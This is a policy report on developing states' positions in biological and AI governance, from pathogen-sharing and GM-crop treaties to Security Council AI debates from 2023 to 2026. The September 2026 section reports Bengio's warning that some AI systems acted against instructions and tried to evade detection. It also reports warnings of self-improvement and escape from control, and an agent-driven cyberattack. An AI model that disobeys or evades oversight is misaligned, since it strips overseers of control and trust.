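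The working group has five days of meetings left, in December 2026, before its mandate expires. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, told delegates in August that he was optimistic, but that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding". Richard Guthrie, who writes the bulletin, heard individual delegates wonder whether to move the work to the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of germ weapons, though no government has formally proposed this. The protocol has no equivalent of Article X, so negotiators would no longer have to balance two mechanisms, but developing states would lose the clause that promises them benefits.

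### Indonesia's viruses

For decades, national laboratories sent influenza samples free of charge to a network run by the World Health Organization (WHO). The network chose the strains for vaccines, which companies then made and sold. By early 2007 the H5N1 bird flu virus had killed more people in Indonesia than in any other country. Indonesian officials learned that an Australian company had developed a vaccine from an Indonesian strain without asking them, and they doubted that Indonesia could buy it in a pandemic. The health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, stopped sending samples.

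Supari based her legal argument on the 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity, which recognises states' sovereign rights over their genetic resources. It is doubtful that these rights cover a virus such as H5N1, because the convention was designed for plants and animals that countries would want to conserve.

Supari's critics replied that withholding samples put everyone at risk, starting with Indonesians. The risk was serious, because without fresh samples scientists cannot tell whether a virus has begun to spread easily between people, or whether a candidate vaccine still matches it. But her prediction about vaccines proved correct two years later, when a different influenza virus, H1N1, caused a pandemic. Wealthy countries had reserved most of the vaccine in advance, and donated doses reached poorer countries mainly in 2010, after the worst had passed. Supari damaged her case by alleging,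 without evidence, that the United States might turn the samples into weapons.

After four years of negotiation, the World Health Assembly, in which all WHO members vote, adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework in May 2011. The framework works through binding contracts, though it is not a treaty. A vaccine or drug company that wants samples must choose at least two commitments from a list. For example, it can donate at least 10% of its pandemic vaccine to WHO as it is produced, reserve 10% for WHO at affordable prices, or license its technology to manufacturers in developing countries. Companies that use the network also pay half of its running costs, which came to $28 million a year.

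Indonesia thus won the principle that those who receive a virus owe something in return. It did not win ownership of its viruses or a guaranteed supply of doses for itself, and it rejoined a sharing system. The framework covers only physical samples of influenza viruses with pandemic potential, not their genetic sequences. There has been no influenza pandemic since 2011, so nobody knows whether companies would hand over the doses while their home governments were short of them.

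### The objection to "health security"

WHO's 2007 annual report, *A Safer Future*, was about "global public health security". When WHO's Executive Board met in January 2008, Brazil led objections to the term. Member states had never agreed on what it meant, and it did not appear in the International Health Regulations, the binding rules on reporting outbreaks. The objectors also worried about priorities, because health security tends to mean stopping diseases that could travel to rich countries, such as a new influenza, rather than those that kill the most people in poor ones. Under the regulations, poorer countries must pay for surveillance that gives others early warning.

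Reporting an outbreak can also hurt the reporting country. In November 2021 South African scientists announced the Omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus. Within days the United States, Britain and the European Union restricted travel from southern Africa, although the variant was already circulating elsewhere.

Few developing states objected to the word "security" during the Ebola epidemic of 2014. Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone appealed to the UN for help, and on 18 September the Security Council declared the outbreak a threat to international peace and security in resolution 2177. About 130 states co-sponsored the resolution, far more than any earlier Council resolution. It called on governments to send medical staff and supplies and to lift travel bans. The three countries had nothing to fear from these measures. The health security agenda of 2007, by contrast, called for samples and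 reports from poor countries and offered them little in return.

### The Pandemic Agreement

COVID-19 made Indonesia's complaint widespread. Rich countries bought far more vaccine than they needed in 2021, while most Africans waited for doses. In May 2025, after more than three years of talks, a committee of the World Health Assembly approved a Pandemic Agreement by 124 votes to none, in a vote Slovakia had insisted on. The 11 abstentions included four G77 members (Egypt, Iran, Jamaica and Paraguay), along with Russia, Italy, Poland and the Netherlands. The United States, which was leaving WHO, took no part. The full assembly adopted the agreement the next day, and WHO describes it as legally binding.

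The agreement's central exchange extends the influenza framework to other diseases. Countries would quickly share pathogen samples and genetic data, and participating manufacturers would aim to make 20% of their vaccines, drugs and tests available to WHO in a pandemic, donating at least half of that. Negotiators could not agree on how this would work, so they left it to an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing. According to WHO, no country can sign or ratify the agreement until the annex is finished.

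Negotiators missed their first deadline, in May 2026, and the World Health Assembly gave them another year. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder 2026), a briefing for a German political foundation, compares the two plans under negotiation in July, one from the African countries and the other from the European Union. Both include a laboratory network under WHO, existing genetic databases and binding contracts. They differ on where samples and data would be held, on what terms others could use them, and when a company would owe something in return.

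That last question is hard because a manufacturer may not need a sample. Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and the American company Moderna designed its vaccine from the sequence within days. Moderna would have owed nothing under a duty to share that covered only physical samples. Extending the duty to data would require databases to track who had downloaded what, which many scientists fear would slow research in an emergency.

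Developing states also want the contracts settled in advance. More than 80 countries, mostly from the African Group and an alliance called the Group for Equity, submitted draft standard contracts in December 2025, according to Buder. Others want the annex to contain only minimum terms, which WHO would then turn into agreements with each company. Ramakrishnan's *WHO* (2026), an account for Third World Network, reports that in September 2026 negotiators were still discussing which pathogens to include. One option was to leave out influenza viruses, which have their own framework. After another round in November, governments again promised to finish by May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026).

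Some people who share the developing states' aim doubt their method. In *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, a note from an American group that campaigns for affordable medicines, Love (2026) argues that making access conditional on benefits gives little reliable leverage, because companies can usually get the same pathogen elsewhere. Love would impose the duty to share benefits when a government authorises or buys the finished product. Nobody would then have to prove which sample a company used.

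The history supports Love's point about leverage. Indonesia had it in 2007 because so many of the human H5N1 cases were there. A virus like the one that causes COVID-19 spreads to dozens of countries within weeks, so one country's refusal to share samples would achieve little. But Love's alternative depends on the governments with the largest markets, and in 2021 several of them used their power over manufacturers to secure doses for their own people first. The European Union, for example, required export permits for vaccines, and Italy used this rule to block a shipment to Australia. A contract signed with a company before a pandemic at least creates a claim that doesn't depend on those governments' goodwill, although they could still block the export.

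### Modified crops

In the 1990s, richer and poorer states also disagreed over trade in genetically modified crops, but their positions were almost the reverse of those on fermenters. American farmers had begun to plant these crops, and most developing states wanted the right to keep them out. Few of these states had laws on modified organisms or laboratories to test them. Many of their farmers saved seed from one harvest to the next, so a modified variety could spread and be very hard to remove. Some major crops had also originated in these countries, which feared harm to the crops' wild relatives.

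The talks collapsed in Cartagena, Colombia, in February 1999. Six grain exporters, known as the Miami Group, refused to let strict rules apply to bulk shipments of maize and soybeans. The group consisted of three rich countries (the United States, Canada and Australia) and three developing countries that had left the G77's common position (Argentina, Chile and Uruguay). Argentina had planted modified soybeans on a large scale since 1996. The Like-Minded Group, which contained nearly all the other developing states, opposed them. Its chief negotiator was Tewolde Berhan Gebre Egziabher of Ethiopia. The European Union, whose consumers distrusted modified food, was closer to Ethiopia's position than to that of the United States.

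Negotiators adopted the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety in Montreal on 29 January 2000. It treats two kinds of trade differently:

- *Seeds and other living organisms for release into the environment.* The exporter must notify the importing country before the first shipment. The importer has 90 days to acknowledge the notice and 270 days to decide after a risk assessment, and its silence does not count as consent.
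- *Grain for food, animal feed or processing.* A government that approves a modified crop for its own market posts the decision in a shared database within 15 days. Other countries can then restrict imports under their own laws, and shipping papers must state that a cargo "may contain" modified organisms.

The importing states got the precautionary principle into the text, so a government may refuse an import even without scientific certainty about the extent of a possible harm. The exporters secured a lighter procedure for grain, which makes up most of the trade.

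The exporters warned that governments would use precaution to shut out competitors or to indulge unfounded fears. Large scientific reviews have since found no evidence that the modified foods on the market are less safe to eat than conventional ones. In 2002 Zambia rejected American food aid containing modified maize, although more than two million Zambians were short of food. But Zambia also feared losing European buyers if the modified grain spread to its fields. And the protocol lets governments weigh effects on wildlife and local livelihoods, which studies of food safety do not address.

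Some governments have changed their position as their economies changed. Brazil joined the protocol in 2003, legalised modified soybeans soon afterwards, and helped block a stricter label for grain in 2005. Nigeria approved a modified cowpea for its farmers in 2019. Uruguay is the only member of the Miami Group to have joined the protocol, so the rules do not bind the United States or Argentina.

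### Gene drives

An ordinary modified gene passes to about half of a mosquito's offspring and soon disappears from the wild if it harms the insects that carry it. An engineered gene drive copies itself from one chromosome to its partner, so nearly all the offspring inherit it, and it can spread through a whole population even if it is harmful. Researchers hope to use gene drives to suppress the mosquitoes that carry malaria. The Cartagena Protocol's system of notice and consent is poorly suited to gene drives because mosquitoes cross borders without an exporter. A country that released the modified mosquitoes could in effect make the decision for its neighbours.

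This time African negotiators helped to resist the strictest rule. When parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity met in Egypt in November 2018, campaigners and a few governments, including Bolivia's, wanted a moratorium on gene drives. About 95% of malaria deaths occur in Africa, and an African Union panel had recommended that year that the continent invest in the research. The parties settled for case-by-case risk assessment and a duty to seek the consent of affected communities where appropriate. They also agreed on the need for regular horizon scanning, or looking ahead for new developments, and set up a process for it in 2022, as Third World Network recounts. In 2024 they added voluntary guidance on assessing gene drives. The Outreach Network for Gene Drive Research, which represents supporters of the research, welcomed the guidance in its *Outcome Statement* (2024).

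African opinion remains divided. In August 2025, Burkina Faso's military government ordered Target Malaria, a research consortium working on gene drives, to stop all its activities in the country. The mosquitoes it had just released were genetically modified but did not carry a gene drive.

The argument has since widened to synthetic biology, the design or redesign of living things, and developing states have split several ways. *CBD* (Sirinathsinghji and Lim, 2026) reports that at talks in Nairobi in July and August 2026, Egypt, South Africa and Tanzania supported a new expert group to assess the field. Argentina, Panama and Zimbabwe opposed it, as did Australia and New Zealand. The Pacific island states wanted thorough assessment and the prior consent of local communities, while the African Group asked for training, money and a fair share of the benefits. Sirinathsinghji and Lim write for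 Third World Network, which favours strict oversight. Target Malaria's *CBD SBSTTA-28* instead stresses how often delegates defended case-by-case, science-based assessment.

Third World Network also warns that, without independent assessment, developing countries could become the targets of Third World Network|"technology transfer agendas" that they are unable to judge. This warning seems odd beside the argument about fermenters, and many of the same governments ask for more technology transfer at the weapons talks in Geneva.

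Security has so far played a small role in the biodiversity talks, though its role is growing. EBSA's *Keeping pace with synthetic biology* (2026), from Europe's association of biosafety professionals, lists deliberate misuse and spread across borders among the worries about gene drives. In Nairobi, delegates strengthened the assessment sections of a draft action plan partly for biosecurity reasons, and no bloc objected that the subject belonged elsewhere. The full conference, held in Armenia that October, adopted decisions on synthetic biology and on risk assessment of modified organisms (CBD Secretariat's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026)).

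### When developing states asked for more control

Most developing states wanted more control where they would exercise it themselves, such as by refusing a cargo of seed or setting terms for a virus sample, and less where a licensing office in a supplier country would decide whether they could buy a fermenter. Inspections under the weapons convention also fit this pattern, because the inspectors would have answered to all the parties.

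Richer states have been no more consistent about caution. The United States defends export licences for fermenters by arguing that a rare misuse could be catastrophic, and it does not wait for proof against each buyer. But when it was selling genetically modified crops, it wanted importers to show scientific evidence of harm before refusing them.

A country's place in the crop trade predicts its position better than its income does. Argentina was a developing country but sided with Canada because both sold grain, and Brazil moved the same way once it grew modified soybeans. The expected benefit also matters. African governments that might have been the most cautious about gene drives had the most to gain from fewer mosquitoes. These are only a few cases, and Zimbabwe's opposition to the expert group in 2026 doesn't fit the pattern easily because the country exports no modified crops.

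Winning control has so far brought poorer countries little money or medicine. The influenza framework has not yet been tested in a pandemic, and the Pandemic Agreement cannot take effect without its annex. In 2024 the parties to the biodiversity convention agreed on the Cali Fund, which companies that profit from genetic data should pay into, but payment is voluntary.

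## How have developing states answered the Security Council's debates on AI?

The Security Council held its first meeting on artificial intelligence on 18 July 2023. Britain called the meeting, as it had called the 2007 climate debate that drew protest letters from the developing states' blocs. Six G77 members sat on the Council in 2023 (Brazil, Ecuador, Gabon, Ghana, Mozambique and the United Arab Emirates). None objected to the meeting, though Brazil and Ghana argued that most of the subject should be handled elsewhere.

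The Council has held three more high-level meetings on AI since then.

| Date | Convened by | Theme | Outside briefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 July 2023 | United Kingdom | Opportunities and risks of AI for international peace and security | Jack Clark (Anthropic), Yi Zeng (Chinese Academy of Sciences) |
| 19 December 2024 | United States | Implications of AI for international peace and security | Yann LeCun (Meta), Fei-Fei Li (Stanford) |
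| 24 September 2025 | South Korea | AI and international peace and security | Yoshua Bengio (Université de Montréal), Yejin Choi (Stanford) |
| 23 September 2026 | France | AI and international security | Bengio again, Sam Altman (OpenAI), Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Clément Delangue (Hugging Face) |

The Council adopted no resolution at its debates on AI. Developing states were therefore responding only to speeches, and their statements are weaker evidence of their views than their votes on resolution 1540 or the 2021 climate draft. Nine of the ten outside briefers, counting Bengio twice, worked for companies or universities in North America.

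Council members have also held informal sessions called Arria-formula meetings, which any member can host. China told the Council in 2023 that it had been the first to raise AI there, at a 2021 Arria-formula meeting on emerging technologies. According to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025), Albania and the United Arab Emirates hosted another in December 2023, on subjects including AI and hate speech. So AI reached the Council partly through developing states, unlike cyber security.

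### July 2023

According to the United Nations' *9381st meeting* (2023), the verbatim record, Brazil's ambassador, Sérgio França Danese, argued that it was premature to see AI mainly as a matter of peace and security, because it had developed mostly as a civilian technology and would probably change societies most through its peaceful uses. He asked the Council "not to overly securitize the topic" by concentrating discussion in its own chamber. He thought the General Assembly was the best place for a long-term discussion and recommended the open working group on cyber security as an example.

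Later in the same speech, Danese issued a "very stern warning" about combining AI with weapons of mass destruction, citing reports that AI-assisted systems could devise new poisonous compounds within hours and design new pathogens. He also wanted the Council to stay ready to respond to incidents and called for rules on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision.

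The two halves of Brazil's speech are compatible because it treated AI in general as a civilian matter and a few of its uses as grave security risks, much as a government might regard chemistry. Brazil therefore objected only in part to framing AI as a security issue. It objected more firmly to the Security Council as the forum for discussing AI, and said a process in the General Assembly would satisfy it.

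Ghana shared the objection to the forum, but for a more practical reason. Its representative said that setting principles "should not be the preserve of the Security Council", because the other UN members had an equal stake and AI would be hard to limit without global consensus. Guterres had told the same meeting that AI tools, unlike nuclear material, can move around the world and leave very little trace. If only the Council's 15 members wrote the rules, a developer could work in another country. Ghana nonetheless compared AI weapons to the atomic bomb, since each country's attempt to gain an advantage would lead others to try to cancel it, and warned that terrorist groups in Africa might be experimenting with the technology. It suggested that states voluntarily notify each other about their military AI systems.

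Mozambique came closest to calling for a treaty. Its deputy foreign minister said that some models had shown abilities beyond their creators' understanding and control, and that catastrophic outcomes were possible. If "credible evidence" emerged that AI posed an existential risk, he said, governments should negotiate an intergovernmental treaty to govern and monitor its use. He did not say who would judge the evidence. He also asked for a global digital pact under which advanced countries would share technological knowledge with countries just starting out. Data, computing power, electricity and skills, he pointed out, are unevenly spread.

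The other three G77 members also wanted international rules, and none of them questioned the Council's right to discuss the subject. Gabon asked the UN for a regulatory framework with control mechanisms, and said that without reliable rules AI could pose a genuine threat to peace. Ecuador wanted a legally binding framework and raised the alignment problem of how to make sure AI serves people and does not destroy them. The United Arab Emirates urged governments to agree on rules while the main parties were still willing to talk. It mildly objected to one kind of remedy, overly rigid rules, which it said could hold back research in emerging countries.

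China objected to remedies more sharply. Its ambassador, Zhang Jun, accused unnamed developed countries of building "exclusive small clubs" and obstructing other countries' technology. The United States had begun restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China nine months earlier. Zhang also said that people must be able to press a "pause button" at critical moments, so he did not oppose all safety measures.

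Russia, which is not in the G77, made the most thorough objection. Its representative said that the Council was not an obvious place to discuss AI and that Britain's background paper had shown no real connection between AI and international security. He had put the question to an AI system and told the Council that it agreed with him. The system's answer listed cyber weapons, autonomous weapons and disinformation as possible threats.

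### The debates of December 2024 and September 2025

Secretary of State Antony Blinken chaired the next formal meeting, which the United States convened on 19 December 2024. Digital Watch's *9821st meeting* lists Algeria, China, Guyana and Sierra Leone among the speakers. Nine months later, South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, chaired a much larger open debate. Open debates admit speakers from outside the Council, and this one had so many that the Council had to resume the meeting twice.

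The six G77 members on the Council in September 2025 were Algeria, Guyana, Pakistan, Panama, Sierra Leone and Somalia. None of them asked the Council to leave AI to other bodies, and most gave it something to do. The United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), an automatic transcript, records their proposals:

- *Somalia* wanted the Council to lead work on guidelines for the ethical use of AI in peacekeeping and security operations, and to support regular monitoring of new threats.
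- *Panama* asked for an international regulatory framework "urgently". It wanted the Council to promote independent auditing of AI systems, and said that companies building large models could not go on escaping public scrutiny.
- *Guyana* held that the Council had a responsibility to ensure responsible use. It said that warring parties were already using AI to get round sanctions, and that the Council could use AI to catch them.
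- *Sierra Leone* proposed a worldwide survey of how armed forces use AI, because there was little data on its effects in conflicts.

The African speakers supported security measures but also described a long history of harm from other people's inventions. Sierra Leone's foreign minister, Musa Timothy Kabba, said ships had brought the slave trade and gunpowder had decimated Africans, and called the subject "quite visceral". Somalia's president, Hassan Sheikh Mohamud, warned of digital colonialism. Algeria's foreign minister, Ahmed Attaf, said Africa has 18% of the world's people but only 1% of its capacity to store and process data. He said the continent refused to become a "lab rat" for new military technology, and asked for clear rules on military AI and equal access to the technology.

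Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, spoke mostly about war. He said that during the 2025 fighting with India, one nuclear-armed state had for the first time attacked another with autonomous loitering munitions (drones that circle an area until they find something to strike). Asif wanted a ban on AI applications that lack meaningful human control, and a voice for developing countries in AI governance. Pakistan had told the Council in 2004 that it could not legislate for the world. In 2025 it asked that AI governance rest on the legitimacy of the UN system as a whole, which leaves open what powers the Council itself should have. One reason Council debates appeal to Pakistan is that it can accuse India in front of the permanent members, as it did in this speech and at the November 2025 climate meeting.

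Guatemala, which had no seat on the Council, made the boldest proposal. Its foreign minister, Carlos Ramiro Martínez, suggested that the Council consider red lines for AI development that threatens peace, according to the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, the transcript of the resumed debate. He named three: recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system helps to build more capable versions of itself; autonomous replication, in which it copies itself without human control; and help with making weapons of mass destruction. Bengio had told the same debate that more than 200 experts and public figures were calling for international red lines. In 2007 most of the G77 had not wanted the Council to discuss climate at all, but Guatemala, a G77 member, was now inviting it to restrict civilian research.

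Few developing states followed Guatemala. Most talked about battlefield weapons, disinformation, peacekeeping and access to technology, and said little about the loss of control that Bengio had described. Their willingness to involve the Council is therefore mostly evidence of how they view military uses of AI, which fall within the Council's mandate under any interpretation. Singapore came closer to Bengio's concern, as it thought that an AI-related incident could cause miscalculation between states and that the Council might need to coordinate a response. Belarus, a member of the Non-Aligned Movement, reported its president's fear that a self-teaching system could doom humankind. It also accused the West of drawing a "silicon curtain" to keep other countries from the technology.

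The objections again came from Russia, which said that the general topic did not fit the Council's mandate, that Western states were over-represented there, and that the new permanent mechanism on cyber security would let all countries take part equally. It also complained that the organisers of the AI summits at Bletchley, Seoul and Paris had left out most developing countries. These were familiar G77 arguments, but none of the six G77 members on the Council repeated the ones about its mandate and Western over-representation.

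One likely reason is that a month earlier the Assembly had created a scientific panel on AI and an annual global dialogue on its governance, which provided the forum that Brazil and Ghana had asked for. Governments have less to lose from a Council debate when they already have a vote elsewhere. Guyana called the two bodies "good entry points" for the Council, and Fiji wanted the Council to consider an intergovernmental process open to others.

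The United States had meanwhile changed sides. In 2023 its delegate welcomed discussion of when and how the Council should act against misuse of AI. In 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that his government would "totally reject" international bodies' attempts to assert centralised control over AI. He also called concern about "so-called existential risk" an ideological fixation, according to the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’*. China's vice-minister, Ma Zhaoxu, called the Council's role in AI governance indispensable. He repeated the complaint about technological barriers and promised developing countries 200 training programmes on AI and the digital economy.

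### September 2026

The meeting of 23 September 2026 was the first of the four to focus on the safety of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Delangue told the Council that a cyberattack on his company in July had involved an autonomous AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks on its own. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), Bengio said that some systems from leading companies had acted against instructions and tried to evade detection. Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) reported warnings that AI systems could soon improve themselves and escape human control.

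Those warnings are relevant to Mozambique's 2023 condition, though Mozambique had left the Council by the time they were made. Agents that disobey and hide are evidence that developers cannot fully control their products, but this falls short of evidence that AI threatens human survival. No state has said how large that gap is. The four briefers asked for cooperation, including common testing standards and a shared system for reporting incidents.

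Seven G77 members held elected seats, and three of them, Pakistan, Panama and Somalia, had also sat on the Council for the 2025 debate. Panama's demand for independent audits came closer than any other earlier statement to what the briefers now wanted. Xinhua's two reports on the meeting described the four briefers and the five permanent members but left out the seven G77 members.

Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, gave the fullest reply to the idea of slowing AI development, according to Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026). He agreed that people should stay in control at every stage of design and development, and should limit the speed and nature of what future systems can do. But he cautioned that efforts to slow the development of the most capable models should not become a new form of gatekeeping. If a few countries set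 the pace while restrictions held the others back, he said, existing divides would widen and a safety agenda could become a strategy of exclusion. He argued that everyone would bear the risks of uncontrolled AI, so the decisions could not rest with "a handful of companies or capitals". He wanted open forums with universal participation under the UN.

This is the complaint about the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty applied to AI. Its strength depends on where governments would set the limit. If a rule slowed only the leading companies, Pakistan would lose little, because it has no frontier developer, and the gap might even narrow. If the rule barred anyone from passing a level that American and Chinese companies had already reached, it would resemble the treaty's cut-off date for recognised nuclear powers.

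Access is a separate worry, and the US export-control order of June 2026 on Anthropic's models gives grounds for it. Two of the briefers shared some of Dar's concern. Bengio listed concentration of power among the three main threats, and Delangue said the biggest risk was an "asymmetry of powerful AI" between a few companies or countries and everybody else.

Kratsios also opposed slowing down, but because the United States did not want other countries to decide how fast its companies could go, whereas Pakistan feared that the United States and a few others would decide for everybody. Xinhua's Chinese-language report, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (Shang and Tan, 2026), quotes him as saying that rapid progress at the frontier was no reason to press the pause button. The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) describes the United States as rejecting international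 AI controls and China as calling for shared global governance. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, gave development and security equal weight and asked for more international solidarity. Dar's speech was closer to China's position, and he noted that Pakistan is a founding member of the AI cooperation organisation that China has proposed.

France, which had convened the meeting, wanted more than either of them. Its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, said that AI capabilities should grow no faster than people's ability to understand, assess and control the risks, and urged governments to write rules together within the UN. Russia's deputy ambassador said that each state should decide for itself how to keep AI under human control, and that any dialogue should be inclusive, run by governments and based on consensus. Shang and Tan do not report him repeating that the Council was the wrong place to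 discuss AI.

### Other Council business in 2026

The Council also discussed AI in more routine meetings. On 2 September 2026 it held an informal interactive dialogue on AI, a private format in which members can talk to outsiders without an official record. *Aware but Unwired* (2026), from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, mentions the dialogue as the latest of many Council discussions on AI.

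Nine days later the Council marked the 25th anniversary of the attacks of 11 September 2001 with a meeting on terrorism, at which militants' use of AI and drones was a main theme. It issued its first presidential statement on terrorism in five years. Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026), a running report that reprints UN News, mentions tense negotiations over the wording on technology. Xinhua's *UN Security Council voices concern over evolving nature of terrorist attacks* (2026) reports that the Council was deeply concerned about terrorists' growing use of new technologies, particularly the internet and drones, but recognised that innovation could also help counter terrorism. Xinhua's summary does not mention AI by name.

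Presidential statements require consensus, so the seven G77 members accepted this text. It is easier for them to accept than a general statement on AI would be, because the Council has dealt with terrorism for decades and the statement asks states to cooperate without setting any rule for technology companies. Climate change entered the Council's decisions on particular countries in much the same way.

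On 24 November the Council discussed whether conflict resolution can keep up as AI and drones change war. Latvia, which held the presidency that month, had promised during the 2025 debate to bring AI back to the Council once it became a member. Guterres told ambassadors that "killer robots must have no place in our future", according to Global Issues. He had asked for a treaty banning such weapons by the end of 2026.

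### What changed in three years

The table sorts the statements by the same categories of objection used for climate. Requests for training, money or access count as objections only if the speaker said that some measure would exclude or harm developing countries.

| Speaker | Objection | What it supported |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil, 2023 | Frame (in part) and forum | Assembly process; norms on autonomous weapons |
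| Ghana, 2023 | Forum | Principles agreed by all UN members; notification of military AI |
| Mozambique, 2023 | None | Treaty if credible evidence of existential risk emerges |
| Gabon, 2023 | None | UN regulatory framework with controls |
| Ecuador, 2023 | None | Legally binding framework |
| United Arab Emirates, 2023 | Remedy (mild) | Commonly agreed rules |
| China, 2023 and 2025 | Remedy | Central UN role; human control |
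| Algeria, 2025 | None | Rules on military AI; equal access |
| Guyana, 2025 | None | Council action against misuse |
| Panama, 2025 | None | Regulatory framework; independent audits |
| Sierra Leone, 2025 | None | Global norms; survey of military uses |
| Somalia, 2025 | None | Council guidelines and monitoring |
| Guatemala, 2025 | None | Council red lines on AI development |
| Pakistan, 2025 | None specific | Ban on uses without human control |
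| Pakistan, 2026 | Remedy and, more mildly, forum | Human control; universal forums under the UN |

Some of these codes are debatable. Pakistan said in 2025 that AI must not become a tool of coercion or technological monopoly, which another reader might count as a remedy objection. The preference for universal forums that Dar expressed in 2026 could be read as support for the Assembly's new dialogue, which he welcomed, and he was making the argument in the Council itself.

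Two of the six developing states on the Council objected in 2023 that it was the wrong forum for AI, and no developing member did in 2025. This doesn't show that any government changed its mind, because other countries held all six seats by then. Elected members also have a reason to favour the Council more than the 178 states outside it do, since they have a vote there for two years. But a seat does not guarantee approval, as Brazil criticised the Council's reach while a member in 2023 and Pakistan did so in 2004. The General Assembly's new bodies probably explain the decline better than Council membership does.

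The objection to treating AI as a security issue was weak from the start. Even Brazil accepted that some uses of AI threaten peace, and by 2025 Russia was almost alone in arguing that AI was not a security issue. Developing states had reason to accept this framing more readily for AI than for climate change. Nobody was asking them to cut emissions or slow their growth, several already faced armed groups with drones, and new rules would mostly bind American or Chinese companies.

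Developing states' objections to proposed remedies have become more specific. In 2023 China objected to trade barriers, and the United Arab Emirates to rigid rules that nobody had yet drafted. By 2026 company leaders and some governments were discussing controls on the speed of frontier development, and Pakistan responded directly to that idea. Developing states had few measures to oppose in the earlier meetings, so they gave up little by approving. Objections to resolution 1540 also became detailed only once there was a draft to read.

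The United States changed its position the most. It chaired a Council meeting on AI in December 2024, and nine months later, under a new president, it rejected international control of the technology. As with climate, the strongest opposition to a larger UN role now comes from a permanent member, which could veto Guatemala's red lines even if all seven G77 members of the Council wanted them.

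## What AI rules and institutions have developing states backed elsewhere?

In July 2023, Brazil and Ghana told the Security Council that most discussion of AI belonged elsewhere. The General Assembly had done little on AI by then, but it has since adopted three general resolutions on civilian AI without a vote, appointed a panel of scientists and set up a yearly conference open to every government. Most developing states have supported these steps. In the First Committee, they have also voted in large numbers for limits on autonomous weapons, which nobody disputes are a security subject.

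### The resolutions of 2024

The United States wrote the first of the three, resolution 78/265, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), which the Assembly adopted on 21 March 2024. In it, governments tied "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI to the UN's development goals for 2030, and called on each other to protect personal data and human rights and to watch for risks. AP's *The UN adopts a resolution* (2024) counted 123 co-sponsors. Only 59 UN members are outside the Group of 77, so at least 64 of the co-sponsors belonged to it.

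China followed on 1 July 2024 with resolution 78/311, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), which concerns the gap between countries that can develop AI and those that cannot. The Assembly encouraged richer members to offer training, joint laboratories, technical help and "the transfer of technology on mutually agreed terms", and asked the Secretary-General to report on the particular difficulties developing countries face. Because the terms must be mutually agreed, the owner of a technology can refuse to share it. According to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support*, the text had more than 140 sponsors, so over 80 of them must have belonged to the G77.

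China's 2021 resolution on peaceful uses of technology won only 78 votes, with 53 against. The 2024 resolution addressed much the same grievance but left out the complaint about "undue restrictions" on exports. Its closest equivalent is a call for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment". China's ambassador, Fu Cong, used that phrase the same day to criticise a planned American rule on investment in Chinese AI. The United States supported the resolution and kept its restrictions. China got consensus by dropping the contested wording, but the resolution required no concessions from its rivals.

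Both resolutions cover only civilian uses of AI. They are not binding, commit no money and set no rules specifically for the most capable models. Fu told reporters that the military side was also very important and that China broadly supported a separate resolution on it. Countries seldom oppose texts like these, so the consensus is weak evidence that developing states would accept rules that placed burdens on them. The long lists of sponsors are slightly better evidence, because each government has to sign on as a sponsor.

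### A panel and a dialogue

In September 2024 the Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact, a framework for cooperation on digital technology, and decided in it to create two bodies on AI. Governments then spent from January to August 2025 negotiating how these would work. The third draft, published that June, added an explicit limit to the non-military domain, according to Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025). The Assembly adopted the final version, resolution 79/325, without a vote on 26 August 2025. The text of *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) sets up the following:

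- *The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. One co-chair comes from a developed country and one from a developing country. The panel reviews existing research and reports once a year, in terms that are "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive".
- *The Global Dialogue on AI Governance* meets for up to two days a year, alternating between Geneva and New York. Governments take part alongside companies, researchers and campaigners. Its subjects include safe and trustworthy systems, gaps in capacity, human rights and open-source models.

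Unlike the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the AI panel does not need governments to approve its report summaries line by line. It can therefore warn more freely, though governments may find it easier to ignore conclusions they did not approve.

Developing states got equal standing in the leadership of both bodies, but little money. The Secretary-General has to support the work "within existing resources", and poorer countries depend on voluntary donations for travel. The bodies are also not permanent. The Assembly may decide whether to continue them at its review of the Global Digital Compact, due in 2027.

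The consensus broke down when the Assembly appointed the panel's members on 12 February 2026. The United States asked for a recorded vote and lost it by 117 to 2, with 2 abstentions. According to the UN's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*, the US delegate called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to focus on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid. The United States was objecting to the Assembly as the forum, the reverse of the G77's objection on climate change.

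Uruguay, speaking for the G77 and China, regretted that anyone had called a vote. It asked for international frameworks that guarantee developing countries a fair part in shaping AI governance. Iran and China also defended the panel. But Paraguay, a G77 member, cast the only other vote against, and Tunisia, also a member, abstained. Ukraine abstained because it objected to the Russian expert. Seventy-two countries did not vote, many more than usual for a prominent subject. If they were merely absent, the 117 votes in favor understate support for the panel.

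### Geneva, July 2026

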